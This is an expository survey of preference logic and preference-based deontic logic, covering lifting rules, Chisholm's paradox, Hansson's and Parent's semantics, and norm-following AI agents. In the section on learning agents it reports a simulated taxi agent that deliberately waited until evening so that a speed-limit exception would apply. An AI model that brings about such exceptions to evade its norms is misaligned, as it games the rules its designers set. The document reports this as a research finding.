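In this example, the ranking compares every pair of situations, but two of the rules leave the propositions incomparable. So a person's preferences can be complete over situations but incomplete over propositions.

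The numbers in the example represent only an order. If we treated them as amounts, we could also compare averages, and A and B would tie at 2.5. Raising the top value from 4 to 10 would break that tie in favour of A without changing anything in the table.

Two of these rules match well-known rules for choosing under uncertainty. Suppose A and B describe the possible outcomes of two actions. Maximax selects the action with the best possible outcome, so it compares best against best. Maximin selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad, so it compares worst against worst. When there are finitely many worlds and they are totally ranked, the for-each-some rule gives the same results as best against best, because the best A-world can serve as the match for every B-world. Egli-Milner then requires A to do at least as well as B on both comparisons. Maximin makes only the worst-case comparison,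 although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links it to Egli-Milner. In the example, maximin selects B, while Egli-Milner ranks neither above the other. Shi and Sun gave complete axioms for Egli-Milner over total preorders in 2021.

### Which rules keep reflexivity and transitivity?

If the ranking of worlds is a preorder, we might expect the ranking of propositions to be one too. In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, Chang (2026) checks which of more than a dozen lifting rules guarantee this for propositions that are true in at least one world.

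Every-against-every is not reflexive, as Kutschera pointed out. It is transitive, but only if the middle proposition is possible, because an impossible q makes both p ≽ q and q ≽ r true whatever p and r are. Van Benthem and colleagues therefore include the condition Eq (q is possible) in their transitivity axiom for this rule. A weaker rule, which requires only that some A-world be at least as good as some B-world, is reflexive but not transitive. If each number is the value of a world, {2} ≽ {4, 1} because 2 is greater than 1, and {4, 1} ≽ {3} because 4 is greater than 3, but {2} is not at least as good as {3}.

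The other four rules keep both properties, although best-against-best and worst-against-worst require each set to have a best or a worst world. Chang explains this by rewriting the rules as tests, one for each world z. Under the for-each-some rule, a set passes the test for z if it contains a world at least as good as z. A ≽ B holds exactly when A passes every test that B passes. Any relation defined this way is reflexive and transitive, because it amounts to inclusion between the sets of tests passed. Under worst-against-worst, a set passes the test for z if it contains no world as bad as z or worse. Egli-Milner needs both series of tests. Chang mistakenly merges them into a single test, which on a total ranking gives only worst-against-worst. Keeping the two series separate repairs the proof.

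Rules that ignore the worlds two propositions share, in the spirit of Halldén's expansion law, can violate transitivity. Suppose worlds a and c tie, b is worse than both, and we apply the for-each-some rule after removing shared worlds. Then {a} ≽ {c} and {c} ≽ {a, b}, but {a} ≽ {a, b} fails because removing a from both sides leaves nothing to match b. Adding the missing comparisons by hand can restore transitivity.

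Chang also proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rule written in first-order logic preserves reflexivity, or whether it preserves transitivity, so each new rule may need its own proof.

We might want a rule to do more than produce a preorder. It seems natural that adding a bad world to a set should make the set worse, but best-against-best ranks {4} and {4, 1} as equally good. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) calls the task of finding a ranking of sets that meets such conditions the "order lifting problem", and notes that there are famous impossibility results about these conditions. We therefore can't assume that some rule satisfies every condition we find attractive.

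### When the ranking of worlds has gaps

A ranking of situations is harder to lift to propositions when it leaves some situations uncompared. Van Benthem and colleagues take von Wright to have meant that every p-world is compared with every q-world, other things being equal. In the weak version, every p-world is at least as good as every q-world. On a total ranking, their language expresses this as U(p → ¬◇≻q), which means that no q-world is better than any p-world. But Ben doesn't rank the concert against the film. The film is not better than the concert for him, so the formula is true when p is the concert and q is the film, even though the concert isn't at least as good as the film for him.

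No other formula of the modal language would do better. If a model has one p-world that is better than its one q-world, adding a second copy of both worlds, unranked against the first, leaves the same formulas true in corresponding worlds. But every p-world is at least as good as every q-world only in the original model. Van Benthem and colleagues conclude that von Wright's notion requires a total ranking. Chang's language, however, has names for individual worlds and can express any lifting rule definable in first-order logic, including this one. So the limit comes from the modal language, and someone whose ranking has gaps can still have preferences in von Wright's sense.

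In *Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures* (1997), Halpern worked out the for-each-some rule for rankings with gaps. He read ≻ mainly as "more likely than", but noted that reading it as "more desirable than" leads to much the same properties. A strict relation can be derived from this rule in two ways, which agree only if the ranking is total. The usual way is to define A ≻ B as A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. Under this definition, Ben prefers "concert or film" to "film", because nothing in {film} is at least as good as the concert, and he prefers it to "concert" for a similar reason. But he doesn't prefer "concert or film" to itself, so being better than q and better than r does not guarantee being better than "q or r".

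Halpern therefore used the other definition, which requires each B-world to be worse than some A-world. Ben then has neither preference, because he likes nothing better than the film or the concert. But if a set is an endless series of ever better worlds, each world is worse than another in the set, so the set would be better than itself. Halpern avoids this by also requiring that no B-world be better than the A-world used for the comparison.

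Apart from ordinary propositional logic and its counterpart for U, Halpern's complete system needs only three axioms:

- ¬(p ≻ p)
- ((p ∨ q) ≻ r) ∧ ((p ∨ r) ≻ q) → p ≻ (q ∨ r)
- U(p → p′) ∧ U(q′ → q) ∧ (p ≻ q) → p′ ≻ q′

The middle axiom is the unusual one. Suppose "dog or cat" is better than "fish", and "dog or fish" is better than "cat". Then for any fish-world, some dog-world or cat-world is better. If it's a cat-world, some dog-world or fish-world is better still, and so on. With finitely many worlds, this sequence must end, and it can only end in a dog-world. So "dog" is better than "cat or fish". Together with the other axioms, this axiom implies transitivity. For total rankings, Halpern adds p ≻ q → (p ≻ r) ∨ (r ≻ q). In both versions, checking whether a formula is valid is co-NP-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than in propositional logic.

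Gaps in a ranking also make it matter whether two worlds can agree on every basic sentence. On Halpern's rule, having a dog can be better than having only a cat, even though neither having both animals nor having only a dog is better than having only a cat. This happens when there are two cat-only worlds, one worse than a world with both animals and the other worse than a dog-only world, with no other comparisons. The two cat-only worlds must then differ in a way the basic sentences don't describe. Models like that of Doyle and colleagues exclude such cases, because they treat a world as just an assignment of truth values to basic sentences. This restriction doesn't matter for total rankings, where one world for each assignment is enough.

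The last of the three axioms suits likelihood better than preference. Getting seafood is at least as likely as getting prawns, so if prawns are more likely than chicken, seafood is too. But someone who prefers prawns to chicken may hate lobster, and then it's odd to say she prefers seafood to chicken.

### Can the rule change while the ranking stays the same?

Chang argues that people switch between lifting rules, and illustrates this with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the first programme when the description gives the number of survivors, and the second when it gives the number of deaths. A change in choice caused by a change in wording is called a framing effect.

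In Chang's account, people rank 600 survivors above 200, and 200 above none, whichever way the choice is worded. The first programme corresponds to the set of outcomes {200} and the second to {600, 0}. Wording about survival leads people to compare the programmes' worst outcomes and so prefer the first, while wording about death leads them to compare the best outcomes and so prefer the second.

Chang proves that we can't describe the same switch of rules as a change in the ranking under a single rule, if both rules agree with the ranking on single worlds, so that {x} ≽ {y} exactly when x ≽ y. Suppose we keep the old rule and look for a new ranking that reproduces every result of the new rule. Those results include comparisons of single worlds, where both rules repeat the ranking. The new ranking must therefore be the same as the old one, so the old rule still gives its old results. In the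 example, best-against-best could make {200} better than {600, 0} only if 200 survivors were better than 600.

The proof is short and convincing, but the experiment is weaker evidence that people switch between these two rules, because neither rule takes probabilities into account. If the second programme had a 99 percent chance of saving everyone, worst-against-worst would still make the first programme better, and it is hard to believe that many people would choose it. The theorem does show that a ranking of worlds doesn't determine a person's preferences between propositions. Software that stores only the ranking also needs a rule to determine which programme the person prefers. Chang's logic evaluates each formula relative to both a world and a lifting rule, and Chang proves its axioms complete.

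### Preferences depend on the alternatives in view

Linguistic evidence suggests that a ranking and one of these rules may not be enough. *On preferring* (Blumberg 2022) examines which inferences people accept between English sentences of the form "she prefers p to q". "You prefer seafood to chicken" seems to imply "you prefer prawns to chicken", but not the other way round. It doesn't imply that you prefer seafood and a burned-down house to chicken, even though that outcome also includes seafood.

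Best-against-best gives the wrong results here. If you love prawns, find chicken average and hate lobster, your best seafood-world has prawns in it, so you would count as preferring seafood to chicken. The rule also fails for Sue, who is deciding whether to insure her $1,000,000 house against fire. The chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000, and the insurance costs $100. She prefers to buy it, although in the best worlds she saves the $100 and there is no fire. Worst-against-worst gets Sue's preference right, but under that rule she would also prefer to buy the same insurance for $900,000.

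Expected value handles Sue's case well, because going without insurance costs her $1,000 on average. It handles the food example less well. Suppose prawns are worth 50 to you, chicken 10 and lobster −10, and that each is equally likely. Seafood then has an expected value of 20, so you would prefer seafood to chicken despite hating lobster. You would also prefer "getting prawns" to "getting seafood", which sounds strange.

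Blumberg solves this by comparing alternatives instead of worlds. Alternatives are mutually exclusive propositions that the context supplies. "She prefers p to q" is true if she ranks every alternative on which p is true above every alternative on which q is true. Her ranking can depend on expected value. Sue's alternatives are buying insurance and not buying it, and buying has the higher expected value. In the meal example, the alternatives are prawns, lobster and chicken. You don't rank both prawns and lobster above chicken, so you don't prefer seafood to chicken. Each alternative must also determine whether p and q are true. None of the three meals determines whether your house burns down, so the sentence about the fire is neither true nor false in that context.

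On this account, a lack of preference is not the same as indifference. Suppose you don't prefer seafood to chicken, because of the lobster, and don't prefer chicken to seafood, because of the prawns. It would be wrong to call you indifferent, but under Halldén's Theory B you would count as indifferent because you prefer neither.

The best evidence that alternatives matter is an example in which someone will hand you one of three envelopes at random. Two are red, containing $100 and $10, and one is blue, containing $50. Blumberg takes "I want a red envelope" to mean that you prefer getting a red one to not getting one. This sounds false if we consider the three envelopes separately, because you would rather have the $50 than the $10. It sounds true if we consider only colour, because a red envelope is worth $55 on average and the blue one is worth $50. Only the alternatives differ between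 the two cases, since your attitude to the money is the same in both.

Blumberg admits he has no detailed theory of how context fixes the alternatives. This makes the account hard to test, since a different choice of alternatives can often explain away a counterexample. On this account, two people with the same ranking of outcomes can also answer the same question about envelopes differently because one is thinking about colours and the other about amounts.

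## Can obligations be derived from a ranking of situations?

Von Wright put duty and prohibition in a different group of concepts from goodness and betterness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he drew no sharp line between the two groups. One could define duty in terms of betterness, so that what ought to happen is whatever happens in the best situations. A machine that stored a ranking of situations would then need no separate list of duties.

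### Chisholm's four sentences

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Its standard version writes the □ operator of modal logic as O and counts only ideal worlds as accessible. Op ("it ought to be that p") is true when p is true in every ideal world. Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Logicians also assume that at least one world is ideal, so Op and O¬p are never both true.

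This logic has some odd consequences. If you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it, because you mail it or burn it in every world where you mail it. A more serious problem concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone breaks another obligation. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm illustrated it with four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
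3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. If g means that Jones goes and t means that he tells his neighbours, the natural translations are Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. But Og and O(g → t) imply Ot, while ¬g → O¬t and ¬g imply O¬t, and Ot and O¬t contradict each other.

Other translations avoid the contradiction but make one of the sentences redundant. If we write sentence 2 as g → Ot, it follows from sentence 4, because the conditional is true whenever Jones does not go. If we write sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world. Nobody breaks a duty in an ideal world, so we can't use ideal worlds to determine what someone ought to do after breaking one.

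### The best of the remaining worlds

Bengt Hansson's remedy in 1969 was to rank all the worlds and make obligations conditional. O(q/p) is true when q is true in all the best p-worlds, and the unconditional Oq is true when q is true in all the best worlds overall. If the ranking is complete and there are finitely many worlds, O(q/p) amounts to a strict preference for "p and q" over "p and not q", where we compare the best worlds in which each is true.

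Suppose that an AI assistant handles a customer's data. It ought not to disclose the data (d), and if it does not disclose them, it ought not to notify the owner of a leak (n). If it does disclose them, it ought to notify the owner. These duties have the same structure as Jones's. Suppose we rank the four worlds like this:

no disclosure, no notice ≻ no disclosure, notice ≻ disclosure, notice ≻ disclosure, no notice

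- O¬d is true, because the best world contains no disclosure.
- O(¬n/¬d) is true, because the better of the two worlds without disclosure contains no notice.
- O(n/d) is true, because the better of the two worlds with disclosure contains a notice.

If the assistant then discloses the data, no contradiction follows, because the disclosure does not change the ranking. O¬n is also true, since the best world contains no notice. It is compatible with O(n/d), so adding a condition can reverse a duty.

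The same three duties would hold if we swapped the two middle worlds, making a false alarm worse than a leak the assistant reported. We would need a further duty, such as O(¬d/n), to tell the two rankings apart. A designer who writes down only the obvious duties has therefore not yet determined the ranking.

If the ranking has gaps, "best" can mean two things. A world is optimal among the p-worlds if it is at least as good as all of them, and maximal if none of them is better. On a complete ranking, the optimal worlds are exactly the maximal ones. But suppose the assistant can notify the owner by phone, which is faster, or in writing, which leaves a record. Its designers prefer either to silence, but have a preferential gap between the two. Both worlds are then maximal among those with disclosure, and neither is optimal.

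If "best" means maximal, the assistant ought to notify the owner and may choose how. If it means optimal, there are no best worlds with disclosure, so any statement is trivially true in all of them, and the assistant ought both to notify the owner and not to. We could avoid this contradiction by requiring at least one optimal world, but then the assistant would have no duty to notify anyone. Maximal worlds are therefore the better choice for incomplete rankings.

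### Conflicting duties

Suppose a court orders the assistant to disclose the data, a contract forbids it, and we cannot rank obeying the court against keeping the contract. Then there is a maximal world with disclosure and a maximal world without it, so on Hansson's rule neither disclosing nor withholding the data is obligatory. But someone who believes in genuine dilemmas would say that the assistant has two duties and can't fulfil both.

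*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) discusses a rule that allows this. O(q/p) is true if q is true in some p-world and in every p-world at least as good as that one. On a complete ranking of finitely many worlds, this gives the same results as Hansson's rule. In the dilemma, no world without disclosure is at least as good as the one where the assistant obeys the court, so Od is true, and O¬d is true for the corresponding reason. These two obligations together do not imply that everything is obligatory.

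Two duties then no longer always imply a duty to do both. This rules out the absurd duty to disclose and not disclose, but it also blocks some good inferences. For example, if someone ought to serve in the army or do civilian service, and ought not to serve in the army, it seems that he ought to do civilian service. We can only reach this conclusion by combining his two duties.

### From a conditional duty to an actual one

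Suppose the assistant has disclosed the data. Our ranking makes On false and O¬n true, even though it seems obvious from the truth of O(n/d) that the assistant now ought to notify the owner. Reaching that conclusion would require factual detachment, the inference from O(q/p) and p to Oq. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, count its absence against preference-based logics, because an autonomous system has to work out which norms apply before it acts.

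Adding factual detachment as a rule would bring back Chisholm's contradiction. Hansson's semantics already supports deontic detachment, which infers Oq from O(q/p) and Op, so O(¬n/¬d) and O¬d give us O¬n. Factual detachment would add On. It is better to read Oq as describing what would be ideal, and to put everything already settled into the condition when we want to find out what the assistant should do now. As Parent notes, Hansson thought of the condition as settled, since nobody can undo what has already happened.

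To detach an obligation, the condition must be settled, not merely true. Suppose a woman would most like to avoid both smoking and cancer, but if she is going to get cancer anyway, she would rather have the pleasure of smoking. She will in fact get cancer, but only because she smokes. If we combine her conditional preference with this fact, we conclude that she should go on smoking. But if she stopped, she would get the outcome she ranks highest. The inference would be reasonable if she already had incurable cancer. The assistant's disclosure is in the past, so we can detach its duty to notify the owner.

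Another reply is to store the norms themselves and compute obligations from them. In input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, a norm pairs a condition with a requirement. The constrained version, from 2001, finds the largest sets of norms that are consistent with the facts. An obligation is whatever follows from the facts together with each of these sets.

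The assistant has three norms: it must not disclose the data; if it doesn't disclose the data, it must not notify the owner; and if it does disclose the data, it must notify the owner. Once it has disclosed the data, the first norm is inconsistent with the facts, so it is set aside when deriving what the assistant ought to do. The other two remain, so the assistant ought to notify the owner. The broken norm is still on the list, so an auditor can see that the assistant violated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this extra layer of norms to the reasons that may lie behind a preference.

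### Exceptions

Some duties conflict with a general rule because they are exceptions to it, and nobody has done anything wrong. In John Horty's example, which Parent discusses, you ought not to eat with your fingers and you ought to put your napkin on your lap, but if you are eating asparagus, you ought to use your fingers. We want to infer that you still ought to put your napkin on your lap when eating asparagus, but not that you still ought to avoid eating with your fingers.

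Hansson's rule does not give us the duty about the napkin, because what is true in the best worlds overall may be false in the best worlds with asparagus. More strangely, the rule implies that you ought not to eat asparagus. If one of the best worlds overall contained asparagus, it would also be one of the best worlds with asparagus, so you would eat with your fingers in it. But nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds overall, so none of them contains asparagus.

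"Don't notify" and "if you disclose, notify" together imply that the AI assistant ought not to disclose, which is right. By the same reasoning, "don't disclose" and "if a court orders it, disclose" imply that there ought not to be a court order, which is absurd. The best-worlds rule treats violations and exceptions alike because both are conditions that are false in the best worlds.

Parent's solution uses two rankings, one for how good worlds are and one for how normal they are, and derives both from explicit rules. One world is at least as good as another if every norm violated in it is also violated in the other. A norm does not count as violated in a world where the condition of an overriding norm is true. A norm overrides another only if its condition is more specific and its requirement is incompatible with the other's. It must also be possible to satisfy the general norm when the specific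 condition is true. Contrary-to-duty norms such as "if you kill, kill gently" therefore do not override "do not kill", since nobody can kill and also obey "do not kill".

Suppose that people normally don't eat asparagus. Leaving out the napkin, the worlds are:

| World | Among the most normal? | Norm violated |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, cutlery | yes | none |
| No asparagus, fingers | yes | the general rule |
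| Asparagus, fingers | no | none |
| Asparagus, cutlery | no | the asparagus rule |

To test O(q/p), we compare the most normal worlds where p and q are both true with the most normal worlds where p is true and q is false. The obligation holds if, for at least one world in the first group, no world in the second group is at least as good.

- You ought not to eat with your fingers, because without asparagus, using cutlery violates nothing and using your fingers violates the general rule.
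- If you are eating asparagus, you ought to use your fingers, because using cutlery violates the asparagus rule.
- It is not the case that you ought to avoid asparagus, because eating it with your fingers violates nothing.

Without the ranking by normality, the general duty would disappear, because eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating something else with cutlery. In earlier work, James Delgrande did not prohibit the exception, but he lost the general duty for this reason.

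Parent proved that a norm remains in force under further conditions if no other norm overrides it and it can still be satisfied. Adding a norm can therefore remove an existing obligation, as it should when someone announces an exception. Parent also proved that, without the normality ranking, the best-worlds version gives the same obligations as constrained input/output logic, provided we first write the exceptions into the conditions of the general norms. For the rule that allows dilemmas, Parent proved only that every obligation in the input/output logic also holds in the ranking, not the converse.

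The solution depends heavily on what the system treats as normal. Parent's full example adds that people in restaurants normally eat asparagus. The definitions then imply that if you are in a restaurant, you ought to eat with your fingers. Adding the condition that you are not eating asparagus reverses the duty, but without that information the system assumes that you are. This may be acceptable if the restaurant serves little else, but a system with a false assumption about what is normal would derive false duties even if its norms were correct.

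### Checking the reasoning by computer

Parent and Christoph Benzmüller have shown that software can check arguments in preference-based deontic logic. In *Conditional Normative Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2024), they embedded a family of these logics in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. Each formula about obligation becomes a statement about the worlds where it is true, so existing automatic provers can work on it. Parent and Benzmüller used this to study which properties of a ranking, such as transitivity, correspond to which laws of obligation. The provers automatically confirmed that the properties guarantee the laws, but they did not confirm the converse.

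They also encoded Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which is that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. A shorter version of the paradox involves three populations. Everyone in A is very happy. A+ contains the same people, just as happy, and others whose lives are less good but still worth living. B is as large as A+, and everyone in it is equally well off, at a level above the average in A+ but below the level in A. Plausibly, A+ is not worse than A, and B is better than A+. Many people also think that A is better than B. These three judgements are inconsistent, because A ≻ B and B ≻ A+ give A ≻ A+ by transitivity, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is not worse than A.

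Some philosophers respond by rejecting the transitivity of "better than", but Parent and Benzmüller's encoding suggests that weakening it may be enough. For example, if we require only that "better than" never forms a cycle, the three judgements are consistent, because A ≻ B ≻ A+ becomes a cycle only if A+ is also better than A. A computer can find and check such options, but it can't determine which of the judgements to keep. Parent leaves mechanising the newer two-ranking system as an open problem.

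### Agents that follow norms

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) uses a ranking of states to control a simulated rescue vehicle. Before each step, the "deontic" agent checks whether another available action would lead to a normatively better state, and if so takes that action instead. In the small grid world used, a state in which the vehicle avoids hazards is better than an otherwise equivalent state in which it enters one.

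In the paper's example, a user tells the vehicle to rescue John. The deontic agent goes around the hazards and reaches him in time. Another agent also avoids hazards but looks for chances to rescue other people, so it turns aside for Sheila and misses John's deadline. A "dutiful" agent makes such detours only when it can still save John, so it rescues him first and then another victim, Max.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues implemented and experimentally compared five kinds of agent. The dutiful agent completed a high share of its assigned rescues and still took opportunities to save others. A ranking based only on hazards does not include the commitment to John, so the designers had to add it separately. The deontic agent also looks only one action ahead, so a safe step can lead it to a place where every further step is dangerous.

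A learning agent can take later consequences into account. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a system that trains an agent by trial and error while a separate component checks whether it has violated a norm. That component contains models of several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, who may disagree about exceptions. For example, if a norm forbids stopping on the road, the company's model supplies the argument that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, and the police model supplies the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby. If the norm still applies after such arguments and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

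For each action, the agent learns to estimate the expected total reward and the expected number of violations. It keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In one illustration, stopping on the road for a passenger is worth 100 but breaks a norm, and driving to a parking space at 70 km/h is worth 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h is worth 60 and at 30 km/h is worth 40, and neither breaks a norm, so the agent drives at 50 km/h. If the designers instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation, a large enough reward could outweigh the penalties.

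Alcaraz ran the system in a taxi simulation on a ten-by-ten grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the agent had learned to avoid violations and earned a reward of 77, out of a possible 79 without violations. The agent showed what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance in a variant with no penalty for waiting before the taxi had a passenger. It waited until evening, when a taxi carrying a passenger counted as late and was therefore exempt from the speed limit.

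The taxi broke no norm, but it brought about the exception on purpose. If the ranking were complete, Hansson's rule would have implied that lateness ought not to happen, which is a sensible conclusion here even though the equivalent one about asparagus is absurd. So a system that never prohibits exceptions needs some other way to determine which exceptions an agent may bring about deliberately. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance, but leaves formal guarantees about the agent's behaviour to future work.

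### When the agent doesn't know which world it is in

Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Water is about to flood both shafts. If we block the shaft they are in, all ten survive, and if we block the other, all ten die. If we block neither, nine survive. It seems clear that we ought to block neither.

The best-worlds rule gives a different answer. All ten miners survive in the best worlds, so the rule implies that we ought to block one shaft or the other. Reasoning by cases leads to the same mistake. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so we ought to block a shaft. Unlike the condition in the smoking example, the miners' location is already settled, but we don't know it.

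*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) avoids this by ranking actions. In its Deontic Action Model Logic, each world has a number for how desirable it is, and the expected deontic value of an action is the average of these numbers over the worlds the agent would consider possible after it. An agent ought to perform an action if no other available action has a higher expected value. If the value of a world is the number of miners saved, blocking either shaft has an expected value of 5 and blocking neither has a value of 9. The logic currently treats all the worlds as equally likely. It also depends on the sizes of the numbers, not just their order. If blocking neither shaft saved 1 miner instead of 9, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but blocking a shaft would be better.

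Cignarale also describes two hospital colleagues, Alice and Bethany. Alice has to choose between a drug that nearly always works, except in patients with a certain allergy, and a drug that works 40 percent of the time for everyone. She doesn't know whether her patient has the allergy, so the expected values are 50 for the first drug and 40 for the second, and she ought to give the first. Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. If she told Alice, the values would be 0 and 40, and Alice ought to give the second drug. Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to tell her.

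The conclusion is right, but the expected values don't fully support it. Bethany considers two worlds possible, one for each drug, with values of 0 and 40. Telling Alice and staying silent both have an expected value of 20 for Bethany, because the calculation leaves out the fact that Alice will choose differently once she knows. The formula Cignarale uses distinguishes the two actions only because it also requires that Alice know about the allergy afterwards.

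Both cases are worked examples, and Cignarale did not run the logic on a computer. The paper includes proofs that the logic is sound and complete, but one axiom is false as printed. O(a|p) means "the agent ought to do a, and p will be true afterwards", and the axiom makes O(a|¬p) equivalent to "a is possible, and O(a|p) is false". Blocking shaft A is not the best action, so O(block A|p) should be false for every p, including negated ones. But if O(block A|p) is false, the axiom makes O(block A|¬p) true wherever blocking A is possible. Adding the condition that a has the highest expected value would correct the axiom.

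Engesser and Ciabattoni deal with uncertainty about which norms apply. They begin with a deliberately simple logic that avoids the problem about the letter by letting only basic statements be obligatory or forbidden, not combinations such as "mail it or burn it". The same action can be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction. Designers state conditional norms explicitly, and factual detachment is an axiom, so the assistant that has disclosed data has an actual duty to notify the owner. The norm for the case where it has not disclosed any stays inactive, so Chisholm's contradiction doesn't arise.

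Designers give every norm a positive weight, and the agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. If the norm against disclosure has weight 5 and the norm requiring a notice after disclosure has weight 2, disclosing with a notice has a total of 5 and disclosing without one has a total of 7. With any positive weights, breaking both norms gives a higher total than breaking only the first. The norms and their weights therefore produce the ranking of worlds that Hansson took as his starting point.

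Norms in this logic can also depend on what an agent believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni's example is an autonomous car that should move right when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, but not if there is a cyclist on its right. The first norm has weight 1 and the second has weight 2. The car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming but doesn't know whether there is a cyclist. Staying in place would certainly violate the first norm, and moving right would violate the second in the worst case. The car therefore stays where it is, even though moving would be better if there is no cyclist.

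This difference disappears if the designers rewrite the norms in terms of the car's beliefs: "move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist", and "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". Staying in place then violates no norm, though the car still fails to make way for the emergency vehicle. Engesser and Ciabattoni proved that the best decision given the agent's beliefs is always the best decision given the facts, under two main assumptions. The agent's beliefs must be true, and they must leave no doubt about which norms exist, whether the norms' conditions hold, and whether the agent complies with them.

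Engesser and Ciabattoni consider the worst case because the possibilities need not be equally likely, and they think averaging them would be unjustified. If we treated the two possibilities as equally likely under the original norms, moving right would have an average penalty of 1, the same as staying. But considering only the worst case is very cautious. With these weights, the car would block an ambulance even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a million.

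They also proved that their logic is sound and complete. When the agent's beliefs settle everything relevant to the norms, they showed that a computer can efficiently translate the decision problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem for which good solvers already exist. A solver must satisfy some conditions and minimise the total weight of the others it violates. They have not yet implemented the translation, and the car is only a worked example.

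## When can preferences be turned into a utility or reward function?

Expected values and norm weights depend on the sizes of numbers, but people mostly express preferences as comparisons. A representation theorem shows that if someone's comparisons obey certain axioms, we can describe those comparisons with a certain kind of utility function. A function whose numerical sizes matter requires stronger axioms than one that only ranks the options.

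### Numbers for a ranking

A utility function u represents a ranking if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. On a finite set of options, a ranking has such a function exactly when it is complete and transitive. Both properties are necessary because any ranking by numbers, like a reward model's, has them.

To build the function, let u(A) be the number of options that A is at least as good as, including A itself. If Ada ranks her evenings concert ≻ film ∼ play ≻ home, they get 4, 3, 3 and 1. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every option counted for B is also counted for A, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≻ B, then u(A) > u(B), because A is counted for itself but not for B. Completeness means that any two options can be compared, so there are no other cases.

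Ben can't rank the concert against the film, so no single function represents his preferences. Many functions still give a higher number to the option he strictly prefers, whenever he has a strict preference. Some of these functions give the concert a higher number than the film and others give it a lower one. He prefers one option to another exactly when all of them give it the higher number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Robert Aumann with showing in 1962 that such a set of functions determines the ranking under fairly general conditions.

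Like the values of the four worlds used to compare lifting rules, these numbers show only an order, so averaging them makes no sense.

Completeness and transitivity are not always enough on an infinite set, as Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose that cars have a safety score and a speed score, each of which can be any real number from 0 to 1. A buyer prefers the safer car, however small the difference, and considers speed only when two cars are equally safe. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it:

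1. Suppose that u does. For each safety score x, the fastest car with that score is better than the slowest, so there is a gap between their utilities.
2. Every such gap contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). Choose one for each x.
3. If x is higher than y, the slowest car with safety x is still better than the fastest car with safety y. The gaps therefore don't overlap, and different safety scores get different rational numbers.
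4. But there are uncountably many safety scores and only countably many rational numbers, so this is impossible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy wrongly suggests that a lexicographic ranking can lack a utility function even on a finite set. If safety and speed were both scored in whole numbers from 0 to 99, 100 × safety + speed would represent the buyer's ranking.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

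To get numbers that we can average, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries in 1944. Write αA + (1 − α)B for a lottery that gives A with probability α and B otherwise, where A and B may be lotteries too. They required these preferences to be complete and transitive, and to meet two further conditions:

- **Independence:** if α is above zero, A ≽ B exactly when αA + (1 − α)C ≽ αB + (1 − α)C. Adding the same chance of C to both sides makes no difference.
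- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, then αA + (1 − α)C ∼ B for some α. Some mixture of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between.

Preferences between lotteries meet all four conditions exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that one lottery is at least as good as another whenever its expected utility is at least as high, and only then. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the prizes, each multiplied by its probability. The proof for finitely many outcomes goes roughly like this:

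1. Take a best outcome and a worst outcome. If they are equally good, give everything the same utility. Otherwise, by independence, a lottery between these two is better the higher its chance of the best one.
2. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. Let u(x) be the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By step 1, only one chance will do.
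3. Take any lottery and replace each prize with the equivalent lottery from step 2. By independence, the result is as good as the original. It now contains only the best and worst outcomes, and its total chance of the best one is the expected utility of the original.
4. By step 1, the lottery with the higher expected utility is better.

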